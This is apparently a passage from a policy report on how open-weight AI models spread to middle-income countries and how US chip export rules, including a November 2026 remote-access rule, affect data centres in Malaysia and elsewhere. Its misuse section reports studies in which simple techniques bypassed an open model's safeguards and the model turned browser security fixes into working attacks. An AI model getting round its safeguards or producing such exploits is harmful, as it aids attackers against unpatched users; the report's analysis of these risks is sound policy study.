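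These lags are far shorter than the decades that earlier technologies took to spread, but they cover only how soon people can download a model. A Kenyan company could download Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after a closed model first reached the same level, but it might not be able to afford to run it. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the world's largest open model, so it needs at least as much memory as Kimi K3.

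### The Chinese lead in downloads

Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and now also lead on several other measures.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, to mid-August | Qwen: 2.045 billion | Google: 418 million; Meta: 227 million |
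| Derivative models on Hugging Face, summer 2026 | Qwen: 151,448 | Google: 82,506; Meta: about 58,000 |
| Tokens through OpenRouter, 3–9 August 2026 | 34.25 trillion | 9.17 trillion |

The second row comes from *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body. The third comes from Hugging Face's summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba also advertises a total of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that Qwen reached this total in six months and compared it with Google's and Meta's figures for 2026, but according to CCPIT it is a cumulative total across all platforms. The comparable Qwen figure is 2.045 billion, still almost five times Google's.

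The last row comes from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many companies' models. Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026) reported the August figures. People's Daily reported that weekly use of Chinese models on OpenRouter had more than tripled by mid-November, to 119.1 trillion tokens. Both newspapers are Chinese state media, but Lambert and Brand found the same pattern in OpenRouter's own data, where Chinese models' share of open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months.

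OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use. People's Daily puts use within China at more than 500 trillion tokens a day, so China uses about as many tokens in six hours as OpenRouter handles for Chinese models in a week. OpenRouter's figures also exclude businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they make Chinese models look more dominant than they are across the whole market.

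### Where the users are

These totals group models by the developer's country, not the user's, so they cannot show how many downloads came from Brazil or Indonesia. Hugging Face (2026) notes that people tend to use models from their own region, so some of the Chinese lead must come from users in China.

The clearest national figures are for South Korea, a high-income country. A think tank there counted 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were built on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*). The Chinese share had been 1.2% in 2023 and 22% in 2025.

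Scientists outside China have been slower to switch. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for the AI models researchers reported using. Its main comparison covers papers that used only one model family, and the percentages are adjusted for research field and date.

| Authors of the paper, 2026 | Used a Chinese open-weight model | Used another open-weight model |
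|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No visible link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers with no link to China were twice as likely to choose a non-Chinese open model as a Chinese one, and most used a closed model. Papers appear months after the work they describe, so the share now using Chinese models may be higher. Dunivin could identify author countries for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, and the study does not separate middle-income countries from rich ones.

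### Why a download is not a user

Hugging Face's public counter records requests for a model's files, and many of those requests come from software. A company's automated testing system that fetches a new copy of a small model every half hour would add 1,440 downloads a month, even if nobody used the model. A Brazilian hospital might download a model once and use it for all its doctors for two years, and a cloud company that keeps its own copy could serve a million customers from one download. The counter also excludes downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

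The automated requests mostly inflate the figures for small models. Six small Qwen models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined. Most downloads are not of frontier AI. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Across Hugging Face, the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million parameters, about one seven-thousandth as many as Kimi K3.

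*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used cleaner data from Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicate requests. Lambert and Brand filtered out suspicious spikes in their older data and argue that the remaining errors do not change the overall trend, because derivative models and OpenRouter traffic show the same trend. This evidence supports the ranking of model families, but none of the totals can be read as a number of users.

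### Local models on foreign foundations

Developers in several middle-income countries have built language models by adapting other developers' open-weight models. In Kazakhstan, a research institute at Nazarbayev University trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on text in Kazakh and other languages, and released the result as KazLLM in December 2024. A month earlier, the Indonesian companies Indosat and GoTo had released Sahabat-AI for speakers of Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, with versions built on Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2.

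Singapore, a high-income country, develops the SEA-LION family of models for the languages of Southeast Asia, including those of its middle-income neighbours. A version released in late 2025 is based on Qwen, which already covered 119 languages, according to People's Daily. In Uganda, a low-income country, a non-profit used Qwen to make a model for 68 African languages, according to InternetUA's *Відкриті китайські ШІ-моделі завантажили понад 10 мільярдів разів у світі* (2026), which cites the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

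The Indian company Sarvam trained its own models from scratch and released versions with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in March 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) includes them in a survey of notable new models. The larger one is still less than a twentieth the size of Kimi K3.

Some of the most practical uses need neither a large model nor an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on their phones, even where there is no signal.

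All these projects show that a fairly small team can adapt or build a model for local needs, but people are unlikely to use a typical release. About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. A local model also has to compete with the big chatbots, which keep improving in the same languages.

### Independence, and what it still depends on

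The argument that open weights make countries more independent is partly legal and partly practical. Hugging Face points out that a government can adapt a model to local data under its own laws and run it on domestic machines, so it relies less on foreign cloud companies. The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *An Open Door* that open models spare poorer countries the enormous cost of training their own and help them avoid lock-in to one vendor.

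Critics reply that switching to open-weight models moves the dependence elsewhere. Dunivin concludes that when scientists switch from OpenAI's models to Qwen or DeepSeek, their dependence is "distributed rather than dissolved". How much a user gains from switching depends on who runs the model and what kind of problem arises.

| Event | Closed model, foreign supplier | Open model, foreign host | Open model, own machines |
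|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withdraws from the country | Service stops | Service continues | Service continues |
| The host closes the account | Service stops | Service stops until the user finds another host | Does not apply |
| A foreign government blocks chip exports | Service continues | Service continues | Existing machines work, but the user cannot add more |
| The developer stops releasing open models | Does not apply | Model slowly falls behind | Model slowly falls behind |

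Only the option in the last column offers real protection against a sudden cut-off, but it requires the expensive hardware and leaves the user dependent on chip suppliers. Developers optimise most open models for Nvidia's chips, whose export the US government controls, although Chinese companies increasingly release models that also support Chinese chips.

Updates are the harder problem, because a developer's next release may be worse, have a stricter licence or never arrive. Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none of it by August, after Llama 4 was poorly received. KazLLM and Sahabat-AI both relied on earlier versions of Llama, so their developers would have to repeat much of the work to move to a stronger model family. Z.ai also changed its terms between releases. GLM-5.2 came under the permissive MIT licence, but the licence for GLM-5.3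 requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

Chinese developers also have commercial reasons to give their models away. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption helps Chinese companies improve their models, and better models attract more users. If most of the world's developers build on Qwen, Alibaba gains influence over tools and technical standards, and its cloud business gains potential customers.

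Depending on a closed-model supplier is riskier than depending on an open-weight developer. A supplier that closes an account can cut off the service the same day, but if a developer stops publishing, users still have a working model and months or years to choose another. Open weights are therefore a useful fallback even for a country that mostly buys closed models, provided someone there has practised running an open-weight model.

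### Misuse and censorship

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and some developers add few to begin with. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic, which published the study, sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM. But according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI reached a similar conclusion about the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused none of the hacking and hazardous biology tasks in SaferAI's test.

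Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 some security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. This result is directly relevant to countries where organisations are slow to install updates.

Defenders can use the same models, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. This matters most to countries that closed-model companies have kept waiting. Brazilian officials were still struggling to get Anthropic's Mythos in September 2026. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. A Brazilian security team could therefore download a comparable tool without anyone's permission. But criminals, who had no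 access to Mythos either, could also download it, so defenders lost the head start that restricted release was supposed to give them.

Supporters of open models also argue, as CSIS reports, that closing a model would not stop the most determined attackers. This argument is weaker when open models reduce the cost and skill an attack requires, because less determined people can then attempt one. After a wave of critical software flaws in October, Lambert (2026), a long-standing advocate of open models, wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the risks had begun to materialise, but saw the intense effort to fix the flaws as a sign that the system was working.

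Censorship is a separate concern with models from China, because Chinese law restricts what chatbots may say about politics. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre is part of a government competing with China, and newer models may behave differently. Censorship hardly matters to a ministry that wants to summarise tax forms, but it could matter a great deal in a history lesson or a news service.

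Open weights make this bias easier to correct than in a closed model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. To do the same, a user needs skilled staff and has to know which topics to check. A government can also use the technique to train its own censorship into a model that had none.

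## What export rules and data-centre counts show about access to chips

Anyone who wants to run a large open-weight model on their own machines needs advanced chips, and the US government can stop companies from selling them. Its export rules set out who may buy the chips and on what terms, and data-centre counts show roughly where the chips have gone.

### How much Malaysia has built

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but official figures make the sector look bigger than it is. Only 55 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating, according to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). In November 2026 the investment minister counted all 117 and gave their maximum power demand as about 23,500 megawatts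 (MW), according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026) puts the country's capacity at 1,400 MW.

| What the figure counts | Malaysia, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approved projects | 117 |
| Data centres in operation | 55 |
| Maximum power demand of approved projects | About 23,500 MW |
| Current capacity | 1,400 MW |
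| Capacity serving the Chinese market (industry estimate) | About 700 MW |

Current capacity is 6% of the maximum demand. Construction takes years, but some of the remaining capacity may never be built. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators sign up early for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, because the possible profit can outweigh the penalty for not using it.

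Malaysia's approvals of data-centre investment had already slowed before the latest US rule. They totalled RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with RM1.25 billion in all of 2021. The total for the first nine months of 2026, which also includes cloud computing, was RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), so the third quarter added about RM28 billion, well below the first-half average of RM48 billion a quarter. One or two very large projects can swing a quarterly figure, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry was already facing questions about financing and returns.

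### Cloud regions in other countries

Power figures are hard to compare between countries because some counts include planned sites and others leave out the data centres that cloud companies build for themselves. It is easier to compare cloud regions, which are groups of data centres from which a company such as Amazon sells computing services. The table shows when the three largest American cloud companies opened their first region in each of five countries, up to the end of 2025.

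| Country | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2011 | 2014 | 2017 |
| India | 2016 | 2015 | 2017 |
| South Africa | 2020 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Indonesia | 2021 | 2025 | 2020 |
| Malaysia | 2024 | 2025 | None |

None of the three had a region in Kenya. A region lets local companies rent computers nearby and keep their data in the country, but it may not offer the newest AI chips.

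Malaysia was the last of the five to get an American cloud region, 13 years after Brazil, yet it became Southeast Asia's fastest-growing data-centre hub. Local demand is unlikely to explain this growth. Most of the new construction is in Johor, a state next to Singapore, which is a high-income country with little spare land or power. Many customers of Johor's data centres are foreign.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

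A chip's location can reveal little about who uses it. According to Tan, the New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore-based cloud-computing company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The data centre belonged to the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. A count by country would list these chips as Malaysian compute, although the chips were American and their user was Chinese.

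Malaysia earns rent, construction work and electricity sales from such an arrangement, but no Malaysian company gets to use the chips. Malaysians also do not need a local data centre to use a chatbot. According to Microsoft's figures, AI use is higher in Viet Nam than in Malaysia, although Viet Nam has no comparable data-centre boom.

The Indian government has focused more on local users. By late 2025 its IndiaAI programme had signed up private data centres with about 38,000 AI chips, which Indian researchers and start-ups could rent at a subsidised price. If each chip used as much power as an Nvidia H200, together they would need only about 50 MW.

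Nobody outside the industry can check how much of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves Chinese customers. Teoh reports that Malaysian law does not require data centres to say who their end users are. People in the industry estimate that half of the capacity serves Chinese customers, but that figure covers ordinary computing, such as running social media sites, as well as AI.

### From country tiers to a list of five

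The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The Biden administration tightened its export controls several times in its final weeks (Cleary, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The most ambitious measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have required a licence for advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three tiers.

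| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 allies, all high-income | Few limits |
| Second | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya and Kazakhstan | A national limit on chips, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
| Third | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Belarus, plus Macau | Almost no access |

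The national limit for a second-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) over three years. TPP is the measure US rules use for a chip's computing power:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit therefore equalled about 50,000 H200s, which would need around 65 MW of power. That would have been plenty for Kenya but very little for Malaysia's data-centre industry, unless most of the chips had gone to companies with special approval.

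The US government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. After protests from the chip industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. It preferred to negotiate with countries individually, as it did over chip quotas for the Gulf states. The rule formally stayed in place for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law-firm alert, notes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

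Other governments and companies added controls in the meantime. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, but not a licence to import them. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* then reported that the US administration was preparing a cut-down replacement for the Diffusion Rule. According to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026), Nvidia told cloud companies abroad in early November 2026 that at least 51% of their business had to come from outside China, and one provider said this would "definitely hurt business".

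The US government had been working on a new rule for months.

### How the November 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally abolished the Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, though the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to four middle-income countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil) and to high-income Singapore, or to transfer them within any of the five. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting other senior officials.

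Exporters need no licence to send the chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but they have to file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

The rule requires licences for some other middle-income countries but not all. It restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries, and Kazakhstan has long been in one of them. India, Kenya and Nigeria are in none of these groups, so their companies can still buy advanced chips without a licence, unless they plan to rent them to Chinese companies.

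The second major change concerns remote access, the use of chips in another country over the internet. In 2009 the Bureau advised that selling computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

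Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, including American-owned ones, although the summary accompanying Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes it as a control on data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

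"Large" means more than 12 million TPP in total. Dividing by the TPP of one chip gives the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent before the data centre needs a licence:

- H200: 12,000,000 / 15,800 = about 760 chips
- B200, a newer Nvidia chip with a TPP of about 36,000: 12,000,000 / 36,000 = about 330 chips

A data centre with 760 H200s needs only about 1 MW of power for its servers. The limit on the number of chips will keep falling as chips become more powerful, unless the Bureau raises the threshold.

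The new threshold is much stricter than Nvidia's limit for large data centres. An operator with 100,000 H200s could rent nearly half of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's policy, but the US government now requires a licence for more than about 760. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by spreading the chips over several linked sites, because the Bureau adds up the computing power of data centres that work as one system.

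The control also covers chips that are already abroad. For example, a Malaysian data centre that legally bought chips for local customers needs a licence to rent a large number of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt from the remote-access control.

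Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal. Data centres that relied on the 2009 advice may therefore face legal risk for past business too. Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

### Two data centres in Johor

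Suppose a Malaysian company and an American company own neighbouring data centres in Johor. Each wants to order 1,000 H200s, which have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, and neither has any Chinese customers yet.

| Who would use the new chips | Malaysian owner | American owner |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian bank | Needs a licence for the shipment | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A Chinese AI company renting 500 chips | Needs a licence for the shipment | No licence, but monthly reports |
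| A Chinese AI company renting all 1,000 | Needs a licence for the shipment and for remote access | Needs a licence for remote access |
| A Chinese online shop's recommendation system | Needs a licence for the shipment | No licence, but monthly reports |

The Malaysian owner always needs a licence, even to serve a Malaysian bank with no link to China, while its American neighbour needs one only to rent a large number of chips to a Chinese AI company.

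A licence requirement can do harm even if the US government approves every application, because the Malaysian owner cannot tell its bank or customers when the chips will arrive, while the American one can order them straight away. Bankers told Teoh they had paused about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres for up to six months, until Washington's plans became clear. One executive said that "the moment the US launches a probe on you, no lender will touch you".

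The exemption depends on who receives the chips, regardless of who owns the building. A Malaysian company could therefore still do business as a landlord, renting space to Microsoft or Amazon, which could bring in their own chips without a licence.

All this favours rented American cloud services over locally owned chips. A headline in The Business Times, the Singapore newspaper that published Tan's report, described the curbs as tilting Malaysia's data centres towards American giants. But the rule is less than three weeks old, and its long-term effect depends on how quickly the Bureau approves licences for local owners. If approval takes only a few weeks, American companies will gain little advantage.

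For the Malaysian bank, the change may hardly matter at first, since it can rent the same chips in the same town from either neighbour. It may even pay less, because if Chinese AI companies give up much of their estimated 700 MW, data centres will have spare capacity and some may cut their prices. Others may fail because they borrowed expecting rent from Chinese companies. Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, thought that up to half of the future capacity that customers have signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

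The greater risk for the bank is dependence. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, which showed how quickly it can close an American service to them. Locally owned chips would keep running after such an order, but the new control on changes of use gives the US government a say in how their owners use them.

### The evidence of diversion

The US government says it chose the five countries because they have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Diversion means sending a chip to a buyer or country other than the one the exporter declared. It differs from remote access, in which the chip stays where it is and only the computing power goes to China.

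Most of the public evidence concerns Megaspeed. Ang reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) that the company allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region. At $30,000 each, that would be up to 250,000 chips, five times the number the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a second-tier country. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections.

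The reported facts point to both kinds of activity. At the Johor data centre, Alibaba reportedly used chips that were still in Malaysia, which would be remote access. In Indonesia, officials who raided a Megaspeed subsidiary found unused server racks with no AI chips. That suggests the chips were never installed there, but it does not show where they went.

A black market is further evidence that chips are diverted. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips has risen to $2.8 million. This price shows strong demand in China, but not how many chips get through or whether they come through Malaysia, Brazil or somewhere else.

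### How the affected governments responded

Malaysia told its data centres to comply and asked Washington to explain the details. The investment minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that he had received no evidence that tenants were illegally re-exporting chips, and that "we cannot simply accuse".

On 10 November the minister said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal request from abroad. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country. By 19 November, AsiaOne was reporting that Malaysia was investigating the company.

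Thailand's deputy commerce minister said the country was prepared for the rule and would look more closely at data centres, because it did not want to become a route for American goods to reach China. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment. Singapore defended its reputation as a business hub. Its authorities had also complained that they "received limited information or assistance" from the United States during a 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

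These governments have little room to resist. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, stricter licensing and a lower status in the US export-control system. Malaysia also has investment from both the United States and China to protect. The United States was its largest foreign investor across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each.

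### Why these five countries, and who will check

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the Bureau for not publishing evidence for each country. The outlet argues that a busy port or a large electronics industry does not prove that a government tolerates smuggling. It also asks whether better enforcement of the existing rules would have worked as well as new licences. Bureaucracy Times is small, but its first objection is easy to check against the Bureau's summary, which gives the same general reason for all five countries.

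The case against Brazil is the least clear. On 24 November the US government added Megaspeed and six related companies to its trade blacklist, which makes it very hard for them to get American technology. They are in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and none is in Brazil. Officials may have secret evidence about Brazil, or they may expect smugglers to move there once Southeast Asia becomes harder to use. Either way, a Brazilian company that wants to build its own AI data centre now has to wait for a licence that an Indian competitor doesn't need.

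Enforcement depends heavily on exporters and data centres, which have to investigate who owns and controls each customer. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary in a third country, because it applies based on the customer's ultimate parent. But a data centre may struggle to trace that parent through several layers of shell companies, and Malaysian law does not require it to report its customers.

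The blacklist shows how easily officials can lose track of companies. It listed three of the seven companies under Malaysia, including PT Megaspeed International. Malaysia's investment ministry replied that PT Megaspeed was not a Malaysian entity and neither operated a data centre nor was a tenant of one in the country. Tan identifies it as Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary. Malaysian officials have since told data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

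The rule's authorship was also unusual. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The Bureau's staff will still have to process the licences.

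Congress may go further, as US lawmakers want to include several export-control measures in the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). The Bureau may also change its rule after the comment period. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12-million threshold and how the Bureau adds up linked data centres.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

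A Malaysian or Brazilian company that cannot get a licence could try to buy Chinese chips. The leading supplier is Huawei. Its main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of an H200's and a third of a B200's. These ratios overstate how useful Huawei's chip is compared with Nvidia's, because most AI software still works best on Nvidia's chips.

The US government has discouraged purchases of Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using the chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A week later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project with 3,000 Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement the next day.

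Limited supply has been another obstacle. The head of the Bureau told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and sell most or all of them to customers in China. He had an interest in showing that US controls were working, and production has probably grown since.

The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. They have been renting American chips in Malaysia and paying black-market prices for others, which they would have less reason to do if Chinese chips were plentiful and just as good. The new rule may worsen the shortage for a while. If Chinese AI companies lose access to chips in Johor, they will need more Huawei chips at home, leaving fewer for Malaysia or Brazil to buy. In the longer run, the extra orders would help Huawei pay for more production.

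## What government agreements promise and what gets delivered

Companies in Malaysia and Brazil now need American permission to import advanced chips, while Qatar's government has negotiated access to as many as 300,000 of them. Such agreements can give a country access that its companies could not buy on their own. But governments usually announce these agreements long before anyone can use the technology, and what they announce can be anything from a vague hope to a finished data centre.

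### A scale from promise to use

Any deal can be judged by how far it has got along a scale of six stages.

| Stage | Evidence that a deal has reached it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | A signed declaration, memorandum or letter of intent | Either side can walk away at little cost |
| Financing | A loan agreement, a budget or money an investor has committed | Costs rise, or the lender pulls out |
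| Export licence | Permission for a stated buyer and quantity | The buyer never places the order |
| Chips delivered | Shipping, customs or company records | The chips wait for power or a building |
| Capacity running | A data centre that accepts customers' work | All the customers are abroad |
| Active users | Logs or surveys of people in the country who use the service | They use it very little |

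Not every deal needs all six. An agreement to supply chatbot subscriptions doesn't require local chips, and buyers in India and Kenya generally don't need an export licence. Parts of one deal can also be at different stages, so how much has reached each stage matters as much as the stage itself. For example, fewer than half of Malaysia's approved data centres are running.

### How the American SI Exports Program works

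The American SI Exports Program, known until this autumn as the American AI Exports Program, carries out Executive Order 14320. It supports consortia of companies that offer full-stack packages. *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) required each package to cover all five layers, from hardware to applications.

The programme also limits where the parts can come from. According to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from majority American-owned companies. No consortium may include a Chinese company or use a Chinese open-weight model. That would probably rule out the Qwen-based version of Singapore's SEA-LION, even though it serves several middle-income countries.

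The Commerce Department can make an exception that lets a "national champion" supply the hardware or model, but only in its home country. An Indian company such as Sarvam might therefore provide the model in a package for India, but not in one for Kenya.

Companies submitted 78 applications between 1 April and 30 June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, or 42% of the applicants. Several companies lead more than one consortium, so Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) counted 19 lead companies.

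The chosen consortia can get four kinds of help:

- **Advocacy:** American officials raise the package with foreign governments.
- **Promotion:** US commercial diplomats show it to buyers as part of a "menu", and it can appear at official events.
- **Licensing:** The government gives priority to the consortium's applications for export licences.
- **Financing:** Officials refer the consortium to federal lenders. The law firm Pillsbury gives the example of ExportAI, an initiative that the US Export-Import Bank launched in May 2026.

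None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a customer. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that a consortium could apply to offer a package to a region or the whole world without naming a buyer. Press reports on the 33 packages name the sellers but no buyer in a middle-income country. Most of the packages have therefore not reached even a statement of intent on the scale above, because that requires a second party.

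On 30 November the department opened a second route for consortia that form around a particular deal. These consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants, which may suit middle-income buyers better. For instance, an Indonesian bank that already rents cloud computing might want only a model and a security system.

Help with licences will be worth more in some countries than in others. Under the new chip rule, a consortium that sells chips to a locally owned data centre in Brazil or Malaysia could gain a lot from a faster licensing decision. It would gain nothing in Kenya, where most buyers need no licence, or when an American cloud company brings in its own chips.

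### Would the sales have happened anyway?

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, published in Just Security before the application deadline, warned that the programme might mostly take credit for sales that American companies would have made without it. Such sales lack additionality, the technical term for a change in outcome caused by government support. For example, if Microsoft was about to sign a contract in São Paulo anyway, an ambassador's help adds nothing to the spread of AI in Brazil.

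The article's main evidence was the department's call for proposals, which named no priority countries and described its four selection criteria in fewer than 70 words. The first project the government marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a high-income ally where American suppliers were already well established. Some of the companies chosen since then also work in many countries. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

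Just Security also argued that the government's involvement could put buyers off. Many countries want American technology without appearing to depend on Washington, and an official American package makes that harder. France, a high-income country, spent years arguing over its decision to keep national health data on Microsoft's cloud before choosing a domestic supplier.

The government's case rests partly on competition with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the programme would strengthen American security, the economy and ties with allies. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American standards spread along with American technology. These benefits go mainly to the United States, but buyers could gain too. Just Security accepts that a complete package may suit inexperienced customers who would struggle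 to assemble one themselves. It also says officials could help when a foreign bank or power company wants assurances that no supplier can give.

The article acknowledges that the deals most in need of government support often have the weakest business case, so a programme that supported only deals that would not otherwise go ahead could end up paying for data centres that nobody uses.

The 45 consortia that the department has not named could eventually serve as a comparison group. If the named consortia win many more contracts than those 45 in countries where they had no previous business, the support probably helped. The comparison would be imperfect, since officials presumably chose the stronger applicants. The new route for single deals could provide better evidence if the department asked each applicant what was blocking the sale, as Just Security recommended.

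GPPi also warns that Washington could use the programme to let a country buy restricted chips only if it buys American models and applications too. Buyers can currently choose individual layers of the programme's offering, so this is not yet a requirement.

### Pax Silica and its middle-income members

The State Department runs a separate initiative, Pax Silica, to make the supply chains behind AI less dependent on China. It covers minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Seven countries, all high-income, signed its declaration in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to the American think tank ITIF (2026). Another document, the AI Opportunity Statement, had 35 signatories.

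At least five signatories of the declaration are middle-income countries. India signed on 20 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026), and the Philippines later became the thirteenth member. In June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) listed Argentina and Kazakhstan among that week's new signatories. El Salvador had joined by September.

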